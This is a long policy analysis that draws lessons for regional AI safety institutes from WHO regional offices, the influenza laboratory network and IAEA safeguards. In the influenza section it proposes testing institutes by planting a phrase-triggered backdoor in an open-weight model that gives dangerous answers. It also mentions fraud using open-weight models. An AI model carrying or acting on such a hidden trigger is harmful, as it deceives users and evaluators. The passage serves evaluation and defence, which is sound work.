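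PAHO still has its own budget. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Projects 30% Reduction in Mid-Level Professionals*, published WHO staff figures exclude PAHO's employees except its head, whose salary comes from Geneva.

The WHO set up the other regional organisations itself. Under Article 44 of its constitution, the World Health Assembly (the yearly meeting of all member states) defines the regions. It can create an organisation in a region if most of the members there agree. The first Assembly defined six regions: Africa, the Americas, South-East Asia, Europe, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific.

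### Who decides what

The Assembly appoints the director-general, who runs the WHO. An Executive Board of 34 people, each from a different member state, carries out the Assembly's decisions. Each region has an office under a regional director and a committee of its governments, which normally meets once a year.

| Question | Answer under the constitution |
|---|---|
| Who chooses a regional director? | The Executive Board, in agreement with the regional committee |
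| Who can remove one? | No article covers this |
| Who controls the budget? | The director-general drafts it and the Assembly approves it |
| Who hires regional staff? | The director-general and the regional director agree on a method |
| Who sets regional policy? | The regional committee, on "matters of an exclusively regional character" |
| What can headquarters order? | The regional office must carry out decisions of the Assembly and the Board, and is under the director-general's "general authority" |

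In practice the region's governments elect a candidate and the Board confirms the choice. The director then answers to both the regional committee, which oversees the office's work, and the director-general, who has general authority over the office. If the two supervisors disagree about who has final authority, the constitution's only remedy is to take the dispute to the Assembly and then to the International Court of Justice, which would be far too slow during an outbreak.

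Regional directors also help decide how the WHO divides its money. According to the WHO manual, the Global Policy Group, in which they sit with the director-general, sets the size of the budget and proposes how to split it between headquarters and the six regions. A regional committee that finds its share too small can recommend that governments in its region pay more.

Neither WHO headquarters nor a regional office can order a government to act. The World Health Assembly can adopt regulations on matters such as quarantine, which bind every member that does not opt out within a set period.

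The WHO also has country offices, which the constitution does not mention. A country office works with one government, mainly through its health ministry, while a regional office may serve more than 30 governments. Nobody elects the head of a country office, the WHO Representative, and no committee of governments supervises the office.

### The Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015

An Ebola outbreak began in West Africa in 2013 and spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. At a press conference in April 2014 the WHO called it unprecedented, but no large international response followed. More warnings came between May and July. The director-general declared an international health emergency on 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). By the UN's count in 2015, the epidemic affected more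 than 27,500 people and killed over 11,000.

At the Board's request, the director-general appointed outside experts to review the WHO's response. They interviewed senior staff and visited the three countries and the African regional office. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found that experienced staff in both Geneva and the African office had reported how serious the outbreak was. Either the reports never reached senior leaders or the leaders did not see their importance. Leaders also worried about challenging governments, some of which at first denied having cases, and remembered being criticized for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza. Different definitions of a case and a reluctance to share data made the spread harder to measure.

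Budget cuts between 2011 and 2013 left the African office with fewer than ten people working on outbreaks and emergencies for the whole region. Country offices complained that headquarters and the regional office did not respond to them and that emergency money arrived late or never.

Regional independence is a poor explanation for the delay. Only the director-general could declare the emergency, and some of the early warnings came from the region. A more centralised WHO with the same leaders might have been just as slow. The African office was weak because it lacked staff, and more independence would not have fixed that.

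The panel recommended that every regional office have an emergency team with the same structure. The team would normally report to the regional director, but in the most serious emergencies it would report directly to the head of a new emergency centre within the WHO. The regional director would stay informed and help win political support in the region.

The panel also considered and rejected handing emergencies to a new agency. It estimated that a new agency would take one to two years and at least $100 million to set up, and would need at least another $100 million a year in overheads, before spending anything on its actual work. The agency would still have to rely on the WHO's experts.

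### How the WHO removed an elected director

Takeshi Kasai became director for the Western Pacific in February 2019. In January 2022 the Associated Press reported that more than 30 staff members had complained to the WHO's leaders about bullying and racism in his office in Manila. Kasai denied using racist language or doing anything else wrong. The WHO put him on leave that August, according to Rappler, and the deputy director-general took over the office.

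The WHO had never dismissed a regional director before, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent, and its constitution gave no procedure for doing so. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Executive Board to Meet on Fate of Western Pacific Regional Director* (2023) reports that board members received a procedure in a confidential briefing note dated 16 November 2022, about three months after Kasai had gone on leave.

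Investigators examined the complaints under the rules that apply to all staff and found misconduct. The region's governments then voted to remove Kasai, the Executive Board met on 6 and 7 March 2023, and the WHO announced on 8 March that it had ended his appointment. *WHO Fires Director of Western Pacific Regional Office for Abusive Behaviour* (Fletcher, 2023) cites people close to the case who said that the investigation had confirmed four of six charges and that the regional vote was 13 to 11.

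The vote would have been a tie if one government had changed sides. Japan, which had backed Kasai's nomination and is a major donor to the WHO, led the opposition to his removal. Governments with a political interest in the result were therefore deciding a case about a manager's treatment of his staff.

The region then waited almost another year for a new director. The Board appointed Saia Ma'u Piukala from 1 February 2024, when Kasai's five-year term would have ended anyway (WHO, *Appointment of the Regional Director for the Western Pacific*, 2024). By then, acting leadership had lasted about a year and a half.

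In a second, similar case, Saima Wazed, the director for South-East Asia and a daughter of Bangladesh's former prime minister, went on leave in July 2025 after Bangladesh's anti-corruption commission had filed fraud and forgery charges against her. The WHO accused her of misrepresenting her academic credentials and of financial fraud over a trip to China. She denies the allegations, and her lawyers attribute the disputed travel claim to an assistant's error involving $901. *Saima Wazed resigns as WHO Regional Director after adverse internal report* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the regional committee recommended ending her appointment. She resigned the next day, before the Board had considered the recommendation. An election for her successor will take place on 24 January, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *Hasina's daughter resigns as WHO regional head after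 fraud allegations* (2026). By then the region will have had an acting head for about 18 months.

In both cases the WHO could remove the director from daily work long before governments voted. This protected staff during the investigation, but it also left Wazed without power for over a year before the committee that had elected her had made any finding.

The WHO has also had difficulty disciplining appointed officials. Fletcher describes three WHO staff members accused of involvement in a managerial cover-up of sexual abuse during an Ebola response in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They kept their jobs after a UN investigation concluded that the rules on reporting abuse did not cover the victims, who were neither WHO staff nor recipients of its aid. Replacing elections with appointments would not by itself have fixed the WHO's disciplinary system.

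### What regional offices do well and badly

The Ebola response shows that having an office in the region is not enough to give the WHO the local knowledge that supporters of regional offices expect. The panel found that early public messages took too little account of burial customs that were helping to spread the virus. It also found that the messages made people less willing to cooperate by stressing that no treatment existed. The panel wanted the WHO to make more use of anthropologists and community leaders. In Liberia, a UN peacekeeping mission did better at reaching people by broadcasting on local radio in 17 languages.

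Political trust is a stronger argument. Governments in the three countries told the panel that the WHO had supported them well, and they respected its technical work. But other organisations complained that the WHO was sometimes too close to those governments, and that the public and partners therefore did not get information in time. The panel proposed giving WHO Representatives a more independent voice and guaranteeing them the support of the regional director and the director-general when a government objects.

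Weaker health ministries needed help. By November 2014, only 64 countries had told the WHO that they had the basic capacities its regulations require for detecting and handling outbreaks. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status. This was a poor result for a system that had had regional offices for more than 60 years, but it does not show how much the offices were to blame. The panel held governments responsible for building these capacities, but recognised that some lacked the resources and needed support from the WHO and other countries. It also objected to countries assessing themselves, and asked for outside checks.

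Critics also say that the quality of regional offices varies. The panel wanted the same emergency structure everywhere, which supports this criticism to some extent, but it visited only one regional office and did not compare its performance with that of the other five. The panel had better evidence of divided responsibility, because some people sent to fight the epidemic still did not know whom they reported to or what they were supposed to do.

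More than 100 people, including former American health, military and diplomatic officials, have defended PAHO in an open letter that credits it with an "unmatched record of protecting health". They know its work well, but the letter is an appeal for funding, so it cannot replace an evaluation.

### Reforms, budget cuts and the American withdrawal

In 2016 the WHO combined its outbreak and humanitarian work into a single Health Emergencies Programme, broadly as the panel had advised. A wider reform, the Transformation initiative, followed in 2017. The WHO Regional Office for Africa says it has more recently clarified which decisions belong to headquarters, the region and country offices.

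The WHO reformed its finances more slowly. In 2015 the panel found that less than a quarter of the budget came from members' dues. Most of the rest was voluntary contributions, which donors had largely reserved for their own purposes. By 2020–21 the share from dues was 16%. In 2022, according to the WHO, member states agreed to raise dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31.

In January 2025, before most of this increase had arrived, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The country had supplied about 18% of the WHO's funding, according to GMA News' *WHO to lose a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026, document shows* (2025), which also reports a projected loss of 2,371 posts. In May 2025, China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reported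 that there was no record of any specific payment.

The WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* puts the remaining shortfall at nearly $1 billion.

The WHO tried to protect its work in countries by cutting more heavily at its Geneva headquarters. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts, but Women Advance Slightly* reports a projected 29% staff reduction at headquarters and its shared services by June 2026, or more than 800 people. Country offices now employ nearly 46% of the remaining workforce.

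Africa's core budget fell 14%, from $1.326 billion to $1.139 billion, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The total core budget fell by a larger percentage, so Africa's share rose from 25% to 27%, but the African office acknowledges that its country offices could give governments less technical support. The WHO Regional Office for the Eastern Mediterranean's *Programme budget 2026–2027* plans for 1,432 positions, down from 2,253. The office lists a vacancy rate of about 30%, so many of the positions cut may have been empty.

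PAHO's separate status allowed the United States to leave the WHO without leaving PAHO, but PAHO still depends heavily on American money and is now short of it. Samantaroy (2026), in *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security*, reports that the United States is responsible for half of members' dues and owes nearly $135 million. PAHO has adopted a 17% budget cut and expects its posts to fall from 1,042 to about 869. The Trump administration has proposed ending the payments in 2027, though Congress could still provide the money.

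### Regional AI institutes

Regional AI institutes are still mostly an idea. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists their possible creation among the topics experts discussed at an Oxford workshop. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an institute that would do research and testing for the whole continent.

Staff at such an institute could serve several countries at once. For example, Kiswahili is spoken in Kenya, Tanzania and several neighbouring countries, so one team could check for all of them whether a model's safeguards hold in that language. The team would mostly need public models and local speakers, which it could get without Washington's permission. The institute would also need enough permanent testers. With fewer than ten specialists for a whole continent, it would be as understaffed as the WHO's African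 office was in 2014.

Being in the region would help much less with model access. During an outbreak, a health office benefits from being near the patients, the samples and the ministry. An institute in Nairobi would be no closer to an unreleased American model than Kenya's government is now. Negotiating for many countries at once did not get the EU early access to Mythos Preview, and an African institute would also lack the AI Office's legal powers unless governments gave it similar ones.

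The Network also has no equivalent of the Health Assembly, the Executive Board or the director-general, so nobody could confirm a regional director's appointment, divide a common budget or take command in an emergency. A regional AI institute would answer only to its own governments at first. PAHO's history suggests that this need not be permanent, since it operated for more than 40 years before the WHO existed and then joined on agreed terms. The Network could likewise admit regional institutes later, perhaps under one of the proposals for tiered membership.

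If a central body did exist, it could adopt the Ebola panel's switch in reporting lines. Suppose testers at an African institute find that a model already on sale can break into payment systems used on several continents. They would normally report to their regional director, but in this case they would report directly to a central emergency team, which would contact the developer and warn other governments. The institutes would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency and who may see the logs, because a dispute over either could delay the warning by weeks.

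The AI institutes would also need common definitions. Health officials in West Africa could not reliably add up their cases because they used different definitions of a case, and AI institutes would have the same trouble combining their results if they counted successful attacks differently.

The founders of a regional institute could avoid some of the WHO's problems by writing a procedure for removing a director before they appoint one. They could decide who may suspend a director, who investigates and how long each step may take, and bar the government that nominated the director from voting. They could also cap the share of the budget that any one member pays. This cap would matter most in the Americas, where the United States would probably be both the largest funder and the home government of the companies whose models the institute wanted to test.

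The WHO's regional offices offer little evidence about leakage, because the laboratories that share virus samples belong to a separate network. Rappler mentions the nearest example, an accusation that Kasai shared confidential vaccine data with Japan. It is unclear whether investigators upheld it. The WHO's constitution forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and a regional AI institute could adopt the same rule. But a tester who expects to return to a government job at home would still have a reason to pass on what they learned, so the institute would also have to limit which logs each person could open.

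## The WHO influenza laboratory network

Twice a year the WHO recommends which influenza viruses the next vaccines should protect against. It relies on patient samples from the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of laboratories in more than 120 countries. Governments and research institutes run and pay for these laboratories. The WHO owns none of them, but it recognises each one for particular tasks and coordinates their work.

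### From a swab to a vaccine

Suppose a woman with a fever visits a clinic in Nairobi in November. A nurse swabs her throat and sends the sample to Kenya's national influenza centre. Staff there run a PCR test, which copies a chosen stretch of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. They find an H3N2 influenza A virus and add the case to their weekly report to FluNet, the WHO's public database. They also send this virus and a selection of other recent ones to a WHO collaborating centre in London.

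The London centre reads the virus's genetic sequence, grows the virus, and checks whether the current vaccine would still work against it. Ferrets infected with the vaccine virus produce antibodies, which technicians dilute in twofold steps to find the highest dilution that still stops a virus from clumping red blood cells. Suppose the antibodies stop the vaccine virus at dilutions up to 1:1,280 but the Nairobi virus only up to 1:160. A twofold difference could be measurement error, but laboratories usually treat an eightfold drop like this one as a sign that the virus has changed enough to matter.

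In February the WHO brings together the directors of the main laboratories to compare their findings and choose viruses for the northern hemisphere's next winter vaccine. They meet again in September for the southern hemisphere. If viruses like the one from Nairobi are spreading widely, the directors may recommend one of them. Laboratories then prepare versions that grow well in production, and manufacturers need about six months to make the doses.

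| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Detect influenza and report weekly counts | National influenza centres |
| Compare new viruses with vaccine viruses; run animal studies | WHO collaborating centres |
| Prepare viruses for vaccine production | Collaborating centres and essential regulatory laboratories |
| Supply materials for measuring a vaccine's strength | Essential regulatory laboratories |
| Issue the recommendation | The WHO, advised by the laboratories' directors |
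| License and buy vaccines | National governments |

WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISRS) in numbers* reports 144 national centres in 114 countries and 3.5 million specimens tested in 2017. The network now has about 150 national centres, but only seven collaborating centres and four essential regulatory laboratories. According to WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026), the collaborating centres are in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the UK and the United States, which has two. WHO still listed the American centres in April 2026, three months after the United States left the organisation.

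The influenza network is a hub-and-spoke design in which a few national laboratories do most of the hub's technical work. These laboratories have high-containment facilities and can run animal studies, which most countries could not afford. In return, WHO notes, the title of collaborating centre raises a laboratory's standing at home and helps it secure government money.

A single recommendation also means that a wrong choice affects many countries. In February 2014 the directors kept the existing H3N2 virus in the northern hemisphere's vaccine. A different variant then spread, and in the United States the vaccine reduced the risk of illness that winter by only about 19%. The directors chose a better match for the southern hemisphere that September, too late for factories to change the northern vaccine. A country choosing alone would probably have done no better, because it would have had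 fewer samples.

### Checking the laboratories

The WHO can add up the national centres' counts only if the centres identify viruses in the same way. It therefore publishes common test protocols, and the collaborating centres supply the reagents (chemicals and antibodies) that the tests require.

Since 2007 the WHO has also sent laboratories test panels, which are sets of numbered tubes whose contents only the organisers know. The laboratories test the tubes and report what they find, and the organisers score the answers. Hong Kong's Centre for Health Protection (2025) organised the 2024 panel and certified, for instance, that Ireland's national laboratory got a full score for detecting influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19.

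*Influenza virus detection*, a review of laboratories in the WHO's Western Pacific region, reports that the share of national centres there with fully correct PCR results rose from 57.1% in 2007 to 84.2% in 2017. The 2017 figure would match 16 of 19 laboratories, so one laboratory can change the score by about five points. The rise is encouraging, but the region includes Japan and Australia, so its scores probably overstate what laboratories in poorer regions could do at the time.

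Fewer laboratories have the harder skills. In the region's first panel on growing and identifying viruses in cells, just over two-thirds of the national centres got at least 80% of the answers right. Only about 51 of the 194 laboratories worldwide that took part in the 2024 programme tested whether viruses were susceptible to the main class of influenza drugs.

AI institutes could use a similar check. An organiser could train an open-weight model to give dangerous answers only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, then send it to every institute along with several unaltered models. Because the organiser planted the fault, the institutes would not have to agree on the right answer. But the exercise would measure only how well they find planted faults, and natural ones may be harder to find. Institute staff would also know they were being tested, as staff at influenza laboratories do, and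 might take more care than usual.

The planted fault would have to be harmless if it leaked. In 2005 a Canadian laboratory found that a test panel from the College of American Pathologists, which was not part of the WHO's programme, contained the virus that caused the 1957 influenza pandemic. Several thousand laboratories in 18 countries had received it, and people born after 1968 had little or no immunity. In 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which hosts a collaborating centre, accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the far deadlier H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. Neither mistake appears to have infected anyone. Sending the panel to so many laboratories made the 2005 mistake more dangerous, but the 2014 case shows that expert laboratories also make serious errors.

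### Why Indonesia stopped sharing

For more than fifty years countries sent viruses to the influenza network without any guarantee of getting vaccines in return. In early 2007 Indonesia refused to continue on those terms. By then H5N1 had killed more people there than in any other country, and the government had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without its consent.

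Indonesia had little prospect of buying such a vaccine in a pandemic, because the world's factories could make far fewer doses than people would need and several rich countries had already reserved part of the supply. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over viruses found in the country and stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO's laboratories. Her ministry also negotiated with the American manufacturer Baxter, offering samples in return for help making vaccines.

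The refusal gave Indonesia bargaining power. Without its samples, the collaborating centres could not tell whether the virus there was starting to spread more easily between people or to resist drugs, and they could not keep trial vaccines up to date. But Indonesians were the most exposed to the virus, so they also had the most to lose if a dangerous change went unnoticed.

In May 2007 the World Health Assembly began negotiations on new terms. They were still under way when the 2009 H1N1 pandemic confirmed Indonesia's complaint. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, while poorer ones waited for donations. The WHO delivered about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

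### The 2011 framework

The Assembly unanimously adopted WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* on 24 May 2011. It aims to improve the sharing of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic and to give developing countries more access to vaccines and other supplies. It does not cover seasonal viruses.

The framework uses two standard contracts. In the first, laboratories in the influenza network agree to share viruses with each other and not to seek patents on them. The second is between the WHO and outside users, such as drug companies. A vaccine manufacturer that signs it must choose at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it is produced, reserving at least 10% for the WHO to buy at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

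Companies that use the influenza network to make vaccines, diagnostic tests or drugs also pay a yearly contribution. The framework sets the total at half of the network's running costs. The WHO estimated those costs at $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies owe about $28 million a year in total. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* explains that most of the money pays for preparedness in countries with weak capacities. The WHO keeps a small share for the next influenza pandemic and uses an even smaller share to run the framework.

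By 2026 the WHO had collected $350 million and signed more than 100 contracts with outside users, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Manufacturers have not yet had to deliver the vaccine share, because there has been no influenza pandemic since the framework began. The contracts bind manufacturers but not the governments of the countries where the factories are. India restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 when its own cases surged, and a government could do the same with influenza vaccine. The US government similarly overrode Anthropic's arrangements with foreign users in June 2026. Manufacturers also have complaints, and International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026) mentions that the drug industry demanded an audit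 of the WHO's influenza programme in November.

### What the money built

The payments have supported 86 countries. South Sudan, for instance, began reporting laboratory data to FluNet and drafted its first national pandemic plan, according to WHO. The head of Egypt's drug regulator says the support helped his agency become the first in Africa to reach a high WHO rating for regulating both vaccines and medicines. Bolivia used the support to train technical staff and improve its laboratories.

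The WHO chose these success stories for an anniversary, and the sums are modest. The entire $350 million, divided equally among the 86 countries over 15 years, would have given each about $270,000 a year. Huvos (2026) acknowledges in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* that the funds are limited and supplement other money.

Direct aid from the United States had already built a lot of capacity. *Improved Global Capacity for Influenza Surveillance* describes a CDC programme and analyses replies from 35 of the 39 countries that took part. The number of these countries that routinely tested for influenza viruses rose from 19 at the start to all 35 by 2013, and the number of specimens they tested each year rose from 81,851 to 542,235. Twelve of the 19 countries that had no national centre gained one, and 28 of the 35 also used their new laboratory systems to test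 for other diseases. The programme was not solely responsible for these gains, because most of the growth in testing came in the year after the 2009 pandemic, when governments had their own reasons to spend more.

Some countries have also moved from supplying samples to doing the network's central work. China's laboratory became a collaborating centre in 2009. As of April 2026, the WHO had recently designated or was about to designate three more, in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong. The African centres will be the continent's first, and the WHO expects all three to help poorer countries build capacity.

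### Pathogen sharing under the Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend this kind of exchange to other dangerous pathogens. Members left the details to an annex that is still unfinished, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. In May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a deal, though Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, and hope to finish before the Assembly meets in May 2027.

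Part of the dispute is about how centralised the system should be. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals from July. In the African countries' "Federated Model", the country that supplies a pathogen keeps control of the samples and raw data, and users get access through national and regional institutions instead of a central store. The European Union's "Hybrid Model" would keep existing laboratories and databases and link them through shared rules, with different levels of access. Both proposals include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to its genetic data, so that others can trace the data's origin.

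The two sides disagree more sharply about when a user should take on obligations. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would link access to benefits from the outset. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September round stressed contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that strict terms for early research could slow it and drive users to get pathogens elsewhere. The drug companies' association, IFPMA, objects in its *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026) to what it sees as a shift away from open sharing during outbreaks. Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that members have also yet to decide whether the new rules should exclude influenza.

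Indonesia's tactic might work less well today. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that controlling access to a pathogen gives countries little leverage because companies can often obtain it from another source. Companies can also design some vaccines from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample. Love proposes imposing obligations when a government authorises a product for sale, since a manufacturer cannot avoid that step.

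### What smaller AI institutes can offer

A dangerous influenza virus can appear in any country, so the collaborating centres depend on the national ones. The most capable AI models, by contrast, come from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. A government without such a company in its country has no model to withhold, and if its institute stopped cooperating, the large institutes could continue most of their work. Smaller institutes can still offer knowledge of local languages, skilled testers and reports of local incidents, but some of these give them more bargaining power than others.

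The Network's joint exercises showed that native speakers find failures that tests in English miss. But once Kenya has handed over a good set of Kiswahili questions, others can run them on each new model without asking Kenya again. The influenza collaborating centres, by contrast, need fresh samples every season because the viruses keep changing. Skilled testers stay useful for longer than a set of questions, but a larger institute or an AI company can hire them away.

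Incident data is the closest equivalent to a virus sample. Suppose criminals in Nairobi run an open-weight model on their own computers and use it to imitate a phone company's customer service. The model's developer cannot see this, but the phone company, the banks and the police can. As the criminals change their methods, a foreign institute that wants realistic fraud tests will need new reports from these organizations every few months. To use this advantage, Kenya would need a body with the staff to collect the reports and the legal authority to share them without exposing the victims.

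Institutes could set standard terms for what a country receives in return for sharing its reports, as the 2011 framework did for viruses. For example, an institute that built a test from Kenya's reports might have to give Kenya the results for every model on sale there, warn it before publishing, and include a Kenyan tester on the team. The institute could promise its own findings and training, but not access to unreleased models.

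Regular payments would be harder to arrange. Drug companies pay into the influenza network because they use its viruses and materials to make their products. An AI company can build and sell a model without using the Network's tests, so it would pay only voluntarily or if a law required it. Love's proposal suggests making the payment a condition of sale. The EU's market is large enough for that to work, and smaller countries might manage it if they set the same condition together. But the condition would not apply to a model its developer kept off those markets, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

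A small institute would gain little by withholding what it has, as Indonesia did. If Kenya kept its fraud reports to itself, foreign institutes' tests would be less realistic, but Kenyans would be the first to lose money to the frauds those tests missed.

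## IAEA nuclear safeguards and the regional inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that countries do not turn nuclear material from power stations and research into weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. Its inspectors have to allow for a government that is hiding something, whereas the laboratories that send influenza samples to the WHO's centres want to know the answer. The IAEA relies on governments' own accounts and, in Europe and South America, on regional inspectorates, but it checks their work and reaches its own conclusions.

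### From a can of plutonium to a conclusion

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect. Each country signs a safeguards agreement based on a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). The agreement covers all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in the country's peaceful nuclear activities.

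Suppose a plant in one of these countries stores plutonium powder in 100 cans of 0.8 kilograms each. The plant's operator weighs every can and records each delivery and shipment. A national authority collects the records and reports them to the IAEA, together with a description of the plant's design. The accounts follow a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

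If a plant starts the year with 80 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20, ships 20 and counts 79.9 at the end, 0.1 kilograms is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because scales are imprecise and powder sticks to equipment. The IAEA investigates when the difference is too large for measurement error to explain.

Inspectors then visit the plant. They compare its books with the national reports, count the cans, and weigh a random sample of them and measure its radiation. They also seal containers and install cameras so they don't need to measure everything again on the next visit. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

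The inspectors take a little powder from a few cans, and the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyse it to find out exactly what it contains. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because specks of dust can reveal work that the state has not declared. The IAEA began this environmental sampling in early 1996, according to an IAEA article on its reforms. It sends the cloths under code numbers to its own laboratory and to laboratories that member states run, usually using more than one so that it can compare the results.

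Finally, IAEA staff in Vienna combine the accounts, measurements and laboratory results to draw a conclusion about the state, and they review that conclusion every year. They aim to detect within a set time that a significant quantity of nuclear material is missing. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The target time for detecting missing highly enriched uranium is one month.

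### Why every state has to keep accounts

The model agreement requires each state to run a national system of accounting and control. Without one, inspectors could weigh every can in a store but would have no records to compare the weights with, so they could not tell whether any cans were missing.

Many countries have little nuclear material and only a few officials to oversee it. A country with very small amounts can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine safeguards procedures. The IAEA publishes forms, templates and implementation guides, including a guide for these countries. It also runs training courses and sends experts to review a country's national system if its government asks. Since 2020, its COMPASS programme has given selected countries more sustained help with laws, training and equipment.

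States must keep accounts of their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, although the help is optional. The AI Network's members have no similar duty. If a central AI body checked national test results, every member would have to produce some. This would build more local capacity than the EU's arrangement, in which the AI Office does the testing. It would also burden the smallest members, so they might need an equivalent of the small quantities protocol. Kenya, for instance, might have to report only on models that its banks and ministries use, with the version, settings and full logs of each test.

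### How many cans to check

Measuring all 100 cans would take a long time, so the IAEA decides beforehand what chance of missing a theft it will accept. Let N be the number of items in the store, r the number of false ones, and b the accepted chance of missing all of them. A thief who wants 8 kilograms from cans of 0.8 kilograms has to replace the contents of ten cans, so r is 10.

If inspectors pick n cans at random, any particular false can escapes them with probability 1 − n/N. If the false cans escape independently of each other, all of them escape with probability (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives:

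n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

For 100 cans (N), 10 of them false (r), and a 5% chance of missing every false can (b), b^(1/r) is 0.741 and n is 25.9. Inspectors who measure 26 cans therefore have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false can.

Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula is an approximation. Inspectors never pick the same can twice, so the chances of missing each false can are not quite independent. In this example, inspectors who check 26 cans have an exact 4.2% chance of missing all ten false ones, and checking 25 would have been enough.

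The more items are false, the fewer inspectors have to measure. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false can among 100, they would have to measure 95. If half the cans were false, six would be enough. But if a thief had taken only a little from each of those 50 cans, inspectors would need instruments precise enough to notice a small shortage. The IAEA therefore measures many items roughly and a few very precisely.

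The formula also assumes that all the items weigh the same. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) states that this is generally untrue to some extent. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* assumes a thief who empties as few items as possible. If four of the 100 cans held 2 kilograms each, this thief would need only those four, and inspectors would have to measure 53 cans to keep the same chance of detecting the theft.

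### A hub that re-runs national AI tests

Suppose the Network's ten members sent a central body a total of 100 test results a year, and the body re-ran some of the tests. A false result could come from an honest mistake, like the fault in Singapore's code in the 2024 pilot, or from a government improving a score to help a national company. If ten of the 100 results were false, the body would have to re-run 26 tests to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

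The computing for 26 tests with ten attempts each would cost only about $44,000 at Zero Energy's median cost of $168 a run. But the body would also need the test material and the same version of each model, with safeguards off if the institute had tested it that way. If developers refused, the body could check only the tests on open-weight models.

The calculation holds only if the body chooses tests at random and keeps its choice secret until the institutes have submitted their results. Otherwise the institutes could take special care over the tests they expected it to repeat. The list of 100 must also be complete, because the body cannot sample a test that an institute decided not to report. The formula treats all results as equally important, although wrongly clearing a model of helping with biological weapons matters far more than getting a mathematics score wrong. The body could put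 tests on the most dangerous subjects in a separate group and re-run a larger share of them.

The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false result. An inspector with a radiation detector can tell an empty can from a full one, but a second AI test may repeat the first institute's mistake or give only a slightly different result. If a re-run exposes a false result with probability d, the body needs n/d re-runs instead of n. If d is 0.5, it needs 52 re-runs instead of 26, and if d is below about 0.26, repeating all 100 tests would not be enough.

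If chance alone made 5% of honest results look false, a sample of 26 honest results would produce at least one false alarm about three times in four. Before accusing anyone, the body would have to read transcripts and compare settings, as the institutes did in their joint tests. If only three of the 100 results were false, 26 re-runs would miss all three about 40% of the time, so a clean sample would not show that all 100 were honest.

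### Euratom and duplicated work

Western European countries set up their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, under a treaty signed in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, says the treaty covers all civil nuclear activities in the EU. When the members without nuclear weapons joined the NPT, they wanted to keep this system. The preamble to their agreement with the IAEA, which Law Insider reproduces, records their condition that the new safeguards not affect the rights and duties of the European Community. It also records that the IAEA has to assure the rest of the world that the safeguards work.

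The IAEA could not rely on Euratom's findings alone, because other countries might suspect European inspectors of being lenient with European plants. So both organisations inspected the same plants. Under one arrangement, IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's inspectors at work. Under another, the two formed joint teams. The European Commission (1979) said this compromise followed "lengthy and difficult discussions".

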